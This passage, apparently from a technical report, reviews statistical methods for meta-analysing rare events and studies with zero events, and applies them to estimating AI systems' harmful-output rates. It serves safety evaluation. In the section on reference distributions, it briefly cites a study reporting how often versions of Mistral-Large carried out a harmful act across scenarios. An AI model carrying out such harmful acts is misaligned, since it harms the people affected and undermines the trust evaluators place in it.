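Fan and colleagues drew all their simulated baselines from one distribution, regardless of the sizes of a study's arms, so the model's assumption was true by construction. That assumption is doubtful for A, B and C. The old system failed in 1.2% of trials in A. At that rate, the chance that all 1000 of its trials in C would be clean is about six in a million. Even at B's observed rate of 0.33%, the chance is only 3.5%. C's task probably provokes fewer failures than the other two, in which case a large clean arm there reflects the task more than the system.

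The beta-binomial model, also a common choice, depends on the same kind of borrowing. In its standard form, the failure rates in the control arms follow one beta distribution, those in the treatment arms follow another, and the odds ratio compares the two means. The model needs no continuity correction, and double-zero studies enter the likelihood like any others. But it does not record which control arm belongs with which treatment arm. Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, name this as the major concern about the model. In medicine, the pairing matters because patients are randomly assigned within trials, not across them. For AI systems, it matters because a system can otherwise look safer when its tasks are easier, a mistake that separate baselines prevent.

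Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, built a paired version of the beta-binomial model, which keeps the arms of each study together. They compared it with the unpaired versions in 12 simulated scenarios of 10,000 meta-analyses each, with control-group risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. On average the models performed similarly. In meta-analyses with few studies and a 1% risk, the standard model's intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time, compared with 95% or slightly more for the paired version. The standard and paired versions had nearly the same bias at higher risks.

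The averages hide some failed model fits. In one simulated meta-analysis, six small studies and one large one showed little difference between the treatments. The paired model gave a log odds ratio of −0.29, but an unpaired one gave about 400 trillion, a sign that the fit had failed. In another dataset, where effects varied enormously between studies, the paired model failed instead.

Mathes and colleagues advise against the unpaired models when studies have unequal arms, which is also when Fan and colleagues found that double zeros matter most. Double-zero evaluations therefore have the most influence where the assumption behind that influence is riskiest. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running both systems the same number of times on every task, which is usually easier with software than with patients.

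### The dispute over dropping double-zero studies

The case for excluding double-zero studies rests on their likelihood. Wolfgang Viechtbauer, who wrote the widely used meta-analysis package metafor, discussed these studies in *metafor*, a 2015 post to a statistics mailing list. He pointed out that they have a flat likelihood under the hypergeometric model and so drop out automatically. He conceded that this may seem counterintuitive, and called the wider question far from settled. Two standard methods, Mantel–Haenszel and Peto, rest on the same model, and he was not ready to scrap them for leaving these studies out.

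In *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene argued for including double-zero trials because such trials show that event rates are low and roughly equal in both arms, and because leaving them out may exaggerate the treatment's effect. They also objected that reviewers commonly include these trials when pooling risk differences but exclude them when pooling ratios. That inconsistency is easier to defend than they suggest, because two arms with no failures limit the difference between the failure rates but not their ratio, as evaluation C shows.

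To measure the effect of inclusion, they reanalysed three published reviews, adding 0.5 to each cell of the trials with an empty arm:

- In trials of low-dose dopamine for kidney problems, more than 70% of the studies had no deaths in either arm. Including them narrowed the intervals and left the estimates alone.
- In trials of antibiotics to prevent rheumatic fever after a sore throat, over half were double-zero. Including them made the benefit smaller, but it stayed statistically significant.
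- In trials of heparin after hip surgery, there were 8 non-fatal lung clots among 245 treated patients and none among 292 controls. A third of the trials were double-zero. Including them removed the statistical significance of the difference in risk. With a correction based on arm sizes, the odds ratio lost its significance too.

The heparin result does change the conclusion, but the evidence is weak for the odds ratio because the added events pull the ratio towards 1, as they did in the corrected analysis of evaluation C.

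Burke, Billingham and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions*, fitted a Bayesian model much like the binomial-normal one to nine small trials of clot-dissolving drugs. The fitting program had trouble with one trial, which had no brain haemorrhages among its 102 patients, probably because a trial with no events sets no lower limit on its own baseline and their prior on the baselines was vague. They kept the trial on ethical grounds, arguing that its patients had consented to take part and their data should count, and applied a continuity correction to it. This argument supports reporting every trial, but adding fractional events does not supply the information about the ratio that the trial lacked.

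Kuss (2015), in *Statistical methods for meta-analyses including information from studies without any events*, compared methods by simulation and recommended beta-binomial regression. He concluded that nobody should still use methods that ignore double-zero studies or apply continuity corrections to them. His example was the bypass data. The original review had left out the 35 double-zero trials and estimated a relative risk of stroke of 0.73 for the newer surgery, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.99. Kuss's model, with those trials included, gave 0.51, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.92. Nearly all of the change came from switching models. Fan and colleagues report that when Kuss fitted the same model without the 35 trials, he got 0.53, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.91.

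A dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, made the question prominent. A 2007 analysis of 48 trials linked the drug to heart attacks, using a method that ignored trials without events. In 25 of the trials, nobody in either arm died of cardiovascular disease. Chen, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (2023), using a method that does not rely on large samples. Including the double-zero trials narrowed the 95% interval for the odds ratio from 0.85–3.80 to 0.96–3.28 for cardiovascular deaths, and from 0.96–2.17 to 0.98–2.12 for heart attacks. They conclude that double-zero trials carry information about the odds ratio, although all four intervals include 1.

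Their narrower intervals are hard to reconcile with their definition. The method keeps an odds ratio if it fits the data under at least one set of baselines. Setting the baselines of the double-zero trials close to zero reproduces the analysis without them, so including these trials should widen the interval or leave it unchanged. The search covers 48 baselines at once using simulated data, and it may have missed combinations that would have widened the interval. Fan and colleagues cite two earlier exact methods in which including double-zero studies always gave wider intervals.

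In some reviews, including or excluding double-zero studies makes no practical difference. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) reanalysed seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, including two double-zero studies that the original review had excluded. The results still supported the claim that greater distance reduces infection. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes an index of how much such studies could affect a pooled result. If the index shows little or no impact, reviewers may leave the studies out of the calculation but should mention them. Otherwise, they should include them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the result with several methods, because whether these studies are informative depends largely on the method's assumptions.

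### Separating chance zeros from near-zero risk

Models with shared baselines assume that an evaluation with no harmful outputs comes from the same population as the rest and had none by chance. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *ZIBGLMM*. If events occur in 1% of trials, the probability of seeing none in 1000 trials is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A double-zero study of that size therefore probably comes from a population with almost no risk, such as healthy young people in a study of severe COVID-19. A small double-zero study may well have had no events by chance. Dropping all double-zero studies discards those that had no events by chance, while treating them all like the other studies ignores differences in risk.

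Their zero-inflated model therefore allows two sources of zeros. With probability π, a study comes from a population with practically no risk and has no events in either arm. Otherwise, its counts are binomial, and the log odds in its two arms come from a shared distribution that allows them to be correlated. If c is the chance that an ordinary study comes out clean, the probability that a double-zero study belongs to the near-zero group is

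π / [π + (1 − π)c].

Suppose π is 0.25 and the ordinary event rate is 1%. For a clean study with 100 trials in total, c is 0.37 and the probability that the study belongs to the near-zero group is 48%. With 1000 trials, that probability is over 99.9%. The largest clean studies therefore have almost no influence on the ratio, which the model estimates only for the population at risk. For AI evaluations, the near-zero group would be tasks on which neither system ever fails. A task on which only the new system almost never fails would not fit, because the model uses the same π for both arms.

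Li and colleagues illustrate the model with 19 studies of misoprostol, a drug for bleeding after childbirth. The original review left out five double-zero studies and found no significant effect on maternal death or severe illness, with a relative risk of 1.67 and an interval from 0.80 to 3.45. The zero-inflated model gave 2.98, with an interval from 1.97 to 4.62, which suggests that high doses are harmful. This change can't be attributed to the five studies, because the Mantel–Haenszel method, which normally gives double-zero studies no weight, gave 2.84. Li and colleagues suggest that the original review measured a different kind of average effect.

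They also applied the model to 1,111 Cochrane meta-analyses in which 15% to 40% of the studies were double-zero. Compared with a conventional analysis that excluded those studies, the estimated effect changed direction in 13% of cases and statistical significance changed in 11%. Compared with a similar model that included them but had no near-zero group, the figures were 4% and 5%. Whether and how double-zero studies were included therefore mattered more than adding the near-zero group, although the first comparison also changes the rest of the model. The true effects in these reviews are unknown, so the changes do not show which analysis was more accurate.

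Measures of fit are also inconclusive. Two common criteria, AIC and DIC, combine how well a model matches the data with a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian zero-inflated model fitted better than its simpler counterpart in 89% of the Cochrane datasets by DIC, but the maximum likelihood version did so in only 36% by AIC.

Each of 18,000 simulated meta-analyses had 10, 25 or 50 studies, a control-group risk of 3%, and an expected 25% or 50% of studies from the near-zero group. Both the zero-inflated models and the simpler ones had less bias than the conventional analysis, which dropped double-zero studies. The zero-inflated model did not always perform better than the simpler one, even though the simulated data contained the near-zero group it assumes. With 10 studies, the maximum likelihood version of the zero-inflated model had the least bias, but with 25 studies, the simpler Bayesian model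 did. With 50 studies, the Bayesian zero-inflated model tended to overestimate the size of the near-zero group.

Li and colleagues intend the method for meta-analyses of about ten or more studies, because with fewer, the fitting may fail or give misleading results. Three evaluations, such as A, B and C, are too few to estimate how many tasks carry practically no risk. A safety suite with dozens of separate tasks might allow that estimate if enough of them produce events.

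## How well does the model perform in simulations and on real data?

Günhan and colleagues tested the 2.82 prior on simulated data with a known true odds ratio. The prior gave less bias and shorter intervals than maximum likelihood or a very wide prior. They did not compare it with a continuity correction, although most medical reviewers use one. Other studies compare corrections with related models, but no published simulation appears to compare a correction with this exact prior in an ordinary two-arm meta-analysis.

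### The simulation by Günhan and colleagues

Each simulated meta-analysis had two, three or five studies. The true average log odds ratio, θ, took one of 13 values from −5 to 5 (odds ratios from 1/148 to 148). This gave 39 scenarios, each with 10,000 simulated meta-analyses. Baseline rates varied uniformly between 0.5% and 5%. Study sizes followed a distribution fitted to Cochrane reviews, with a median of about 148 patients, and each patient had an equal chance of joining either group. The heterogeneity, τ, was 0.28, a typical value for medical meta-analyses.

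The team fitted the binomial-normal model to these data once by maximum likelihood, once with a vague prior on θ (standard deviation 100), and once with the weakly informative prior on θ (standard deviation 2.82). Both Bayesian fits used the same half-normal prior on τ and the same wide priors on the baselines.

Maximum likelihood performed worst. It failed to converge most often when many studies had an arm with no events, which was most common at θ = −5 and became less common as θ rose. The team excluded the failed runs, which left the easier datasets, and still judged its bias unacceptably high whenever θ was zero or below. The vague prior did better, but its estimates were too low in the same scenarios, so it exaggerated protective effects. The weakly informative prior erred the other way, giving estimates too close to no difference when a treatment was strongly protective. All three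 methods improved as the number of studies grew.

The simulated baseline rates were evidently the control group's rates, because the number of empty arms fell steadily as θ rose. In the fitted model, the baseline is the midpoint between the two arms, which would produce as many empty arms at θ = 5 as at −5. With the control group's rates as the baseline, the treated group's event rate at θ = −5 averages about 0.02%, and only about one in 70 studies of median size would have any events in the treated group.

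Some of the simulated studies are much larger than the median, so three studies together have about ten control events on average. If we set τ to zero and assume equal arms, ten events in the control group and none in the other give a posterior median of −3.6 under the 2.82 prior, with an interval from −7.0 to −1.0. These data rule out a weak effect but cannot distinguish −4 from −6, so the prior pulls the estimate up from the true value of −5.

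The prior's 95% intervals contained the true θ more than 95% of the time at every value except −5, where coverage fell below 95%, probably because an event occasionally occurs by chance in the treated group. With ten control events and one treated event, the interval runs from about −4.5 to −0.5, which excludes −5. A θ of −5 is an extreme case, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1/148, but the direction of the error matters in less extreme cases too, because a developer using this prior will tend to understate a very large improvement.

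High coverage is weaker evidence for the prior than it seems, because all 13 true values lie inside the prior's own 95% interval, from −5.52 to 5.52. An analyst who ignored the data and always reported that interval would have covered the truth every time. The prior also limits the length of the intervals, which partly explains why they were shorter than those of the other two methods. The simulation shows that the prior works well when the true value lies within the range the prior was built for, but it did not test values outside that range.

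Maximum likelihood underestimated τ, while both Bayesian versions slightly overestimated it. In further simulations with baseline rates of 5% to 20%, maximum likelihood had coverage below 95%, but the bias and overly wide intervals seen with both maximum likelihood and the vague prior were less severe. The choice of prior on θ therefore matters most when events are rare.

Later simulations support a weakly informative prior on the effect. *Comparing various Bayesian random-effects models for pooling randomized controlled trials* (2024) tested four versions of the binomial-normal model, and this prior outperformed a non-informative one in each. But the version that included the treatment effect in the control arm's risk did not perform well. That description fits the coding used by Günhan and colleagues, which subtracts half the log odds ratio from the control arm's log odds. The prior may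 do better in a model that adds the full log odds ratio to the treated arm's log odds. *Rare events meta-analysis using the Bayesian beta-binomial model* (2023) found that a weakly informative prior on the effect also improved bias, squared error and coverage in the beta-binomial model, but advised caution when data are extremely sparse.

### The transplant studies

Günhan and colleagues also applied the model to a review of two drugs that suppress the immune system after liver transplants in children. One outcome was post-transplant lymphoproliferative disease, an abnormal growth of white blood cells. Three studies reported it:

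- 0/12 control patients and 0/18 treated patients (double-zero)
- 0/54 control patients and 1/54 treated patients (single-zero)
- 1/36 control patients and 1/36 treated patients.

With the 2.82 prior, the odds ratio was 1.99, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 25.35. The original review reported a risk ratio of 1.60, with an interval from 0.20 to 12.67. Odds ratios and risk ratios should be nearly equal for events this rare, so most of the difference comes from the method.

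The published figures are a continuity-corrected result. Adding 0.5 to each cell of the single-zero study, dropping the double-zero study and pooling the other two with inverse-variance weights gives a risk ratio of exactly 1.60, with an interval from 0.20 to 12.67. Keeping the double-zero study and correcting it too lowers the risk ratio to 1.32. The example therefore includes the comparison missing from the simulation, but only for one dataset whose true effect is unknown.

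Two of the three cases were in treated patients, which suggests an odds ratio of about 2. As a check on the model's estimate, setting τ to zero and combining the split of the three cases with the 2.82 prior gives a median of 1.98 and an interval from 0.18 to 27. This interval is just as wide as the one that allows for uncertainty about τ, so that uncertainty doesn't explain why the model's interval is wider than the published one, although Günhan and colleagues suggest it might. The published interval is narrower largely because the continuity correction adds half a case to each arm of the single-zero study and then counts both halves as data.

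The prior had little effect here, and all three fitting methods gave similar estimates. Both groups had at least one case across the studies, so the data were not separated and the maximum likelihood estimate was finite. However, the software issued a warning that this estimate might be unreliable. Evaluations A, B and C are a harder test because all seven events came from one system.

The review's data on deaths were less sparse: 12 of 144 control patients and 11 of 201 treated patients died, with at least one death in every arm. The model gave an odds ratio of 0.57 (interval 0.21 to 1.46), and the published risk ratio was 0.61 (interval 0.27 to 1.37). For both outcomes, maximum likelihood estimated τ as exactly zero and gave shorter intervals than the Bayesian versions. Those intervals are probably too short, because three or four small studies cannot show that heterogeneity is absent.

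### Corrections and mixed models

*Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case for corrections. It compares them with a mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood, which estimates the average log odds in each arm and lets the log odds in both arms vary between studies. The simulations covered meta-analyses of 3, 6 and 12 studies, with risk ratios from 0.2 to 5 and 10,000 repetitions per setting. The comparison used each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated and true risk ratios.

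With three studies, the corrections were more accurate than the mixed model in nearly every setting, and with six they were still more accurate in most. With 12 studies, the mixed model was usually the most accurate. The best correction was a new "hybrid" version, which adds 0.5 to the number of events in each group but adjusts the two group sizes differently. Wei and colleagues recommend the hybrid when there are few studies and the mixed model when there are many.

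This result is weaker evidence about rare harms than it appears. The control group's risk could be anything from 1% to 99% for most protective effects, and the median control group had only about 28 patients, so many arms had no events because the studies were small, not because the events were rare. The simulation also discarded every double-zero study. Squared error on the risk ratio itself heavily penalises a few enormous estimates, which favours any method that pulls estimates towards 1. Continuity corrections and the 2.82 prior both do this, but the mixed model in this comparison had no prior to do so.

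*Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* suggests having at least ten events in total across both arms before using such a mixed model. Evaluations A, B and C have only seven.

Wei and colleagues also applied the methods to seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, the same data that an earlier reanalysis used. Four were single-zero studies and two were double-zero, so only one had infections in both groups. A risk ratio below 1 means greater distance was associated with fewer infections.

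| Method | Risk ratio without double-zero studies | With double-zero studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 correction | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.73) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| Correction based on arm sizes | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.57) |
| Hybrid correction | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.72) | 0.21 (0.05 to 0.81) |
| Mixed model, log odds scale | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.55) | 0.29 (0.10 to 0.64) |

All the intervals exclude 1, so the choice of method does not change the broad conclusion. Including the double-zero studies moved every estimate closer to 1, by about as much as switching from a correction to the mixed model did. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the table cannot show which method is more accurate.

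In *Meta-analysis of rare adverse events in randomized clinical trials*, Hong, Wang and Rosner (2020) simulated risks closer to the failure rates of interest. They compared 15 methods on meta-analyses of 30 studies, with 50 to 1000 patients per arm and average risks as low as 0.2%. At that risk, an average of 18 of the 30 studies had an arm with no events when the treatment had no effect.

The corrected methods had little or no bias when both groups had the same risk, but they were badly biased at the lowest rates when treatment doubled the risk. Even the Mantel–Haenszel method, which had little bias on the raw counts, became badly biased when 0.5 was added. A correction pulls the estimates for the two groups towards equality, which does no harm if the true risks are equal, so a simulation with no true difference will make corrections look better than they are.

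Bayesian logistic models with vague priors also did poorly at low risks, and were biased even when treatment had no effect. These models resemble the binomial-normal model with a vague prior on θ. Hong and colleagues did not test a weakly informative prior on the effect, so their results are evidence against only the vague version. A model that puts beta distributions on each group's risks did best overall, but the simulation favored it because the researchers drew the risks in the two arms independently. Knowing which arms belonged to the same study therefore gave no information about their baselines.

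### The 2026 test of beta-binomial models

Mathes and colleagues set out mainly to compare beta-binomial models with one another, but they also included a continuity-corrected method, a standard random-effects analysis with an adjustment that widens the intervals when there are few studies. The median number of studies was three in half of the 12 scenarios and nine in the other half, and the median study had about 100 patients. When the risk in the control group was 1% and the treatment had a real effect, 77% of studies had no events in at least one arm, and 40% had none in either arm.

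The simulated data came from a random-effects model of log odds ratios, so the beta-binomial models had no built-in advantage. The corrected method still had the largest and most frequent errors. With few studies, its intervals contained the truth more than 97% of the time, but they were often so wide that it rarely detected a real effect. All the methods had low power in those scenarios, though the standard beta-binomial model had the highest.

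The correction did have the practical advantage of always giving an estimate, whereas the standard beta-binomial model converged in about 95% of runs in most scenarios and the two other versions in 88% to 95%. The beta-binomial models were not reliably calibrated either. When there were typically nine studies and the control risk was 2%, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 91% to 93% of the time.

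For the 60 heart-bypass trials, the corrected analysis left out the 35 double-zero trials and gave an estimate much closer to no difference than any of the beta-binomial models. This is consistent with the bias seen in the simulations, although the true effect of the newer surgery on strokes is unknown.

These simulations show that the 0.5 correction is a poor choice when events are rare and a real difference exists. None of them includes the 2.82 prior, so they do not show that it is the best replacement.

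### The prior and standard methods on real reviews

*Tackling Rare Events in Network Meta-Analysis* (Friedrich, Nevière and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulation closest to the missing one. A network meta-analysis compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. The simulation tested three Bayesian models: one with non-informative priors, one with non-informative priors and a continuity correction, and one with narrower priors on the treatment effects, the heterogeneity or both. The models with non-informative priors often failed to converge. Narrower priors reduced that problem and gave estimates with little bias. This supports choosing a narrower prior over adding events to the data, but the setting was more complicated and the simulation didn't directly test the 2.82 prior.

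In *A re-analysis of about 60,000 sparse data meta-analyses*, Schulz, Kramer and colleagues (2024) applied the model of Günhan and colleagues to Cochrane reviews that had few trials or trials with no events. They also fitted a mixed model, a beta-binomial model and several standard methods. The methods generally gave similar odds ratios but differed in precision.

In the reviews with empty arms, the binomial-normal model's intervals were about as long as those from two standard methods, DerSimonian–Laird (an inverse-variance method) and Peto. The mixed and beta-binomial models gave longer and more variable intervals. In the reviews with two to five trials, 9,404 effects were statistically significant under DerSimonian–Laird. Of these, 2,387 (25%) were no longer significant when the data were refitted with the binomial-normal model, and 6,673 (71%) were no longer significant with the beta-binomial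 model.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the binomial-normal model's narrow intervals may result from its prior. Narrow intervals are useful if they still cover the true value often enough, but researchers can check this only in simulations, not on real reviews. The agreement with older methods on real reviews could therefore mean either that the prior has added useful information or that the model's intervals are too narrow. Schulz and colleagues still consider both this model and the beta-binomial promising for trials without events, but they advise against relying on any single method when data are sparse.

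### Applying the results to AI evaluations

The simulated baseline rates of 0.5% to 5% are far higher than the rates of the rarest AI harms. But when events are rare, the information in an evaluation depends mainly on the expected number of events, which is the failure rate times the number of trials. In a simulated study of median size, the control arm has about 74 patients, so the expected number of events is between 0.4 and 3.7. For an AI evaluation with 1000 trials per arm and a failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number is one per arm, so the results of Günhan and colleagues are relevant to it. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number falls to 0.01, and the evaluation would need hundreds of thousands of trials to match the average simulated study.

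Below that level, good coverage is little evidence that the model performs well. Most evaluations would be double-zero, and the interval for the odds ratio would stay close to the prior's, as it did for evaluation C. If the true ratio were 1, the interval would contain it, but only because the prior's interval already did.

The simulation also makes a deterioration easier to detect than it would be in an AI system that rarely fails. At θ = 2, the treatment multiplies the odds of an event by 7.4, which raises the rate from 2.75% in the control group to about 17% in the treated group and produces many events even in small studies. If an update makes an AI system's failure rate 7.4 times as high, starting from 1 in 100,000, there is still an 80% chance of seeing no failures in 3000 trials of the new system. The model's good performance for harmful treatments therefore does not show that it would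 detect a harmful update.

Günhan and colleagues also simulated their data from the same kind of model they fitted. The true effects were normally distributed across studies, and the true τ of 0.28 was close to the prior's median of 0.34. Effects varied much more in the simulation by Hong and colleagues. In its most variable setting, each arm's risk could fall anywhere between zero and twice the average, which corresponds to a τ of about 1.4. The half-normal prior puts only about 0.5% probability on values that high. If effects varied that much between tasks, the prior on τ could make the interval for the average effect too narrow.

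None of these simulations includes repeated runs of the same prompt or judges that miss events. If an evaluation has either, evaluators cannot assume that the model's 95% intervals will contain the true failure rate as often as they did in the simulations.

The ranking of methods can also change with the way researchers generate the data, as *Comparison of Pooling Strategies for Meta-Analysis involving Rare Events* (Tobeck, 2025) notes, citing two studies. Hong and colleagues found a similar reversal between simulated and real data. A logistic model that also shrinks the studies' baselines towards a common average was among the worst in their simulation, but it fitted the heart-attack data from the rosiglitazone trials best in three of the four selections of trials they analysed. An evaluator choosing between a correction and the 2.82 prior would learn more from simulating their own test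 suite, with its actual trial counts, repeated prompts and plausible failure rates, than from either medical ranking.

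## When does a reference distribution from unlike tasks mislead?

The 2.82 prior performed well in simulations whose true effects lay within the prior's own range. Analysts usually base a prior's centre and width on a collection of earlier results, called its *reference distribution*. For the 2.82 prior, the supporting collection is the Cochrane record of medical treatments. For a prior on one system's failure rate, it might be the system's results on other tasks. If those tasks differ from the new one, the prior can make an unsafe system look safe or a safe system look unsafe, and a run with no harmful outputs can reveal only the second mistake.

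### Exchangeability

Statisticians call it *borrowing* when an analyst uses results from some tasks to judge another. Borrowing rests on *exchangeability*. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) describes this as a judgement that effects may differ but that nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. The analyst only needs to have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect more failures on one task than on another. The tasks need not have equal failure rates or be a random sample from a larger population.

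Under draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), groups are not exchangeable if seeing their outcomes without labels would help you guess which group is which. Ordinary customer questions and jailbreak attempts fail this test, because anyone shown failure rates of 0.01% and 10% would correctly guess which rate belonged to which group.

An analyst who knows of an important difference can include it in the model and treat only the remaining variation as exchangeable, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability. How well this works depends on the relationship used to make the adjustment. Williams and colleagues tried such an adjustment when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. They fitted a line relating earlier models' results on deliberately challenging prompts to those models' real failure rates, and applied it to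 the new model's results. Among categories whose real rate had changed by more than half, they could compare this forecast with one from replayed conversations in four cases, and the forecast from challenging prompts had the larger error in all four.

Differences between tasks can also change how systems compare. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models as agents in 600 conditions with all the relevant facts and 5,452 with one fact removed. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similarly safe with full evidence but showed different patterns of failure when a fact was missing. An evaluator who knows that a new task will omit relevant facts has a reason not to take the reference distribution from tasks that supply them all.

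Even exchangeable tasks can give a misleading prior if the analyst sets its width wrong. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports how often three versions of Mistral-Large carried out a harmful act in ten scenarios, with 240 runs of each. For one version, the rate ranged from 36.2% to 92.5%. The standard deviation across scenarios is about 0.94 in log odds. Pooling all 2,400 runs gives a rate of 63.3%, with a standard error of 0.04 in log odds. A prior with that width would describe the average of these ten scenarios well, but it would be more than twenty times too narrow for predicting the rate in an eleventh.

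### A reference that is too safe

The next three cases are invented. In the first, an evaluator has tested a system on many easy tasks and summarised the results as a normal prior on the log odds of failure, with centre −9 and standard deviation 1. The centre corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.012%, or one in 8,100. The new task is harder, and the system fails on it once in 1,000 trials.

Before any trial on the new task, the prior's 95% upper limit is 0.064%. An evaluator without a prior would need about 4,700 trials with no failures to reach that limit. The true rate is higher, at 0.1%, but the system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the upper limit falls to 0.047%, less than half the true rate.

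The clean run adds little to this reassurance. It raises the probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% from 98.2% to 99.5%, and lowers the median estimate from 0.012% to 0.011%. The FDA warns of the same problem in trials that test adult drugs in children. If the prior includes the adult results at full weight, the adult data alone would already meet the usual criteria for success, regardless of the results in children.

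With this prior, the estimate would still be too low after one or two failures. The posterior mode is 0.026% after one failure in 1000, about a quarter of the true rate, and 0.054% after two.

Software benchmarks include tasks that every earlier agent failed but a new agent solved. *HSPR* (2026) predicts a coding agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, by running the agent on a small share of the tasks and using earlier agents' results. On the full version of the benchmark, no agent in the reference set had succeeded on 41.3% of the tasks, but new agents succeeded on 1.84% of those. A reference made of zeros would be equally unreliable if the rare event were a harmful output instead of a success.

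A reference distribution can also lead evaluators to undertest the tasks where it is wrong. When *HSPR* borrowed information through groups of similar tasks and allowed the new agent to depart from the earlier pattern, it used 13.2% of its test runs on tasks that no earlier agent had solved, compared with 0.19% without the groups. A safety evaluator who skips tasks because earlier systems never failed on them will rarely discover that a new system fails on them.

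### A reference that is too harmful

Suppose the reference consists of adversarial tasks, on which systems fail about 10% of the time. The prior is centred at log odds of −2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 95% of its probability lies between failure rates of about 4% and 23%. The new task is ordinary, and the system has no failures in 1,000 trials.

The equation for the posterior mode gives a failure rate of 0.97%. At that rate, a clean run of 1,000 trials has a probability of about 0.00006. Nearly the whole posterior lies above 0.30%, the exact 95% upper bound from the run alone. More testing corrects the estimate slowly, since the mode reaches 0.1% only after about 18,800 clean trials, whereas the exact bound reaches it after about 3,000.

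This prior looks weak at a failure rate of 10%, where its *effective sample size*, the number of trials it is worth, is only 44. But the effective sample size grows as failures become rarer, as it does for the 2.82 prior, and is about 4,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The FDA advises sponsors to calculate it over the whole plausible range of outcomes, which would reveal how strong this prior is at low failure rates.

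The error is cautious, but it might lead a developer to delay a system that is safer than whatever is used in its place, or to run thousands of trials to outweigh a prior that never applied to the task.

### Effects larger than the reference allows

In the third case, the evaluator borrows a range of differences between systems instead of a failure rate. The old system is known to fail 20% of the time, and the new one has no failures in 1,000 trials. The 2.82 prior on the log odds ratio then gives the new system's log odds a normal prior with a mean of −1.39 (the old system's log odds) and a standard deviation of 2.82.

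The posterior mode for the new system is a failure rate of 0.07%, with a 95% interval from about 0.003% to 0.32%. This is a good estimate if the true rate is 0.1%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1/250, exactly at the edge of the prior's 95% range. If the true rate is one in a million, the same data give an estimate about 700 times too high. In simulations by Günhan and colleagues, a milder version of this pull towards no difference reduced coverage at a true log odds ratio of −5.

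The prior's pull is more dangerous when the new system is worse. Suppose the old system fails in 0 of 1,000 trials and the new one in 5 of 1,000. The maximum likelihood estimate of the odds ratio is infinite. If the analysis uses only how the five failures split between the systems, the 2.82 prior gives a posterior mode of about 14, a median of about 21 and a 95% interval from 1.7 to about 1,100. A finite estimate is more useful than an infinite one, but if the old system's true failure rate is one in a million and the new one's is one in 200, the true odds ratio is about 5,000, which is above the whole interval.

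The Student t prior that Bartoš and colleagues fitted to medical reviews is narrower. With it, the same five failures would give a median odds ratio of about 2.4, which looks almost harmless. That width is sensible in medicine because few drugs change the odds of an outcome more than fivefold, but a software update that accidentally disables a safeguard can change the odds of failure by much more.

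The size of an effect on one task also doesn't determine its size on another. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, the SA version of Mistral-Large had seven times the odds of the Helpful version in a scenario about a precursor shipment, but half the odds in two others. The log odds ratios across the ten scenarios have a standard deviation of about 1. The half-normal prior on heterogeneity puts only about 5% of its probability on values that high.

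### What a predictive check can detect

The usual defence against a bad reference is to check for *prior-data conflict*, which occurs when the observed result would be surprising under the prior. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) discusses a trial of the antibody secukinumab. The trial's designers summarised eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients as a Beta(11, 32) prior on the placebo response rate. If four of six new placebo patients had responded, that result would have had a probability of 4.3% under this prior but 14.3% under a uniform one, which suggests some conflict.

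The check works well on the reference that is too harmful. A clean run of 1,000 has a probability of about one in four billion under that prior, so the evaluator should discard the prior. The same run has a probability of 84% under the reference that is too safe, so that prior passes easily, even though the system's true failure rate is eight times the rate at the prior's centre.

The asymmetry holds for any clean run. The probability of no events, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises, so shifting a prior towards lower failure rates can only make a clean run more probable. Zero events can therefore never show that a reference assumes too low a failure rate. A very long clean run can contradict a reference that assumes a low rate, but only by suggesting that the true rate is even lower. For example, 100,000 clean trials would have a probability of 1.5% under the prior centred at −9.

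The check can expose the dangerous mistake only when a run contains several failures. Under the safe prior, a run of 1,000 has three or more failures about 0.7% of the time, so three failures would clearly conflict with that prior at the 1% level. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has three or more failures in only 8% of such runs.

A larger test is more likely to detect failures, but Kaur proves that, for a given maximum number of trials, there is a failure rate below which no clean run can be informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. The observed failure rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure. A stricter judge that also flags borderline outputs raises that rate, and may raise it enough for the test to distinguish systems again. The evaluator would then be measuring borderline outputs, and would still have to show how they relate to the serious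 ones.

### Heavier tails and discounts

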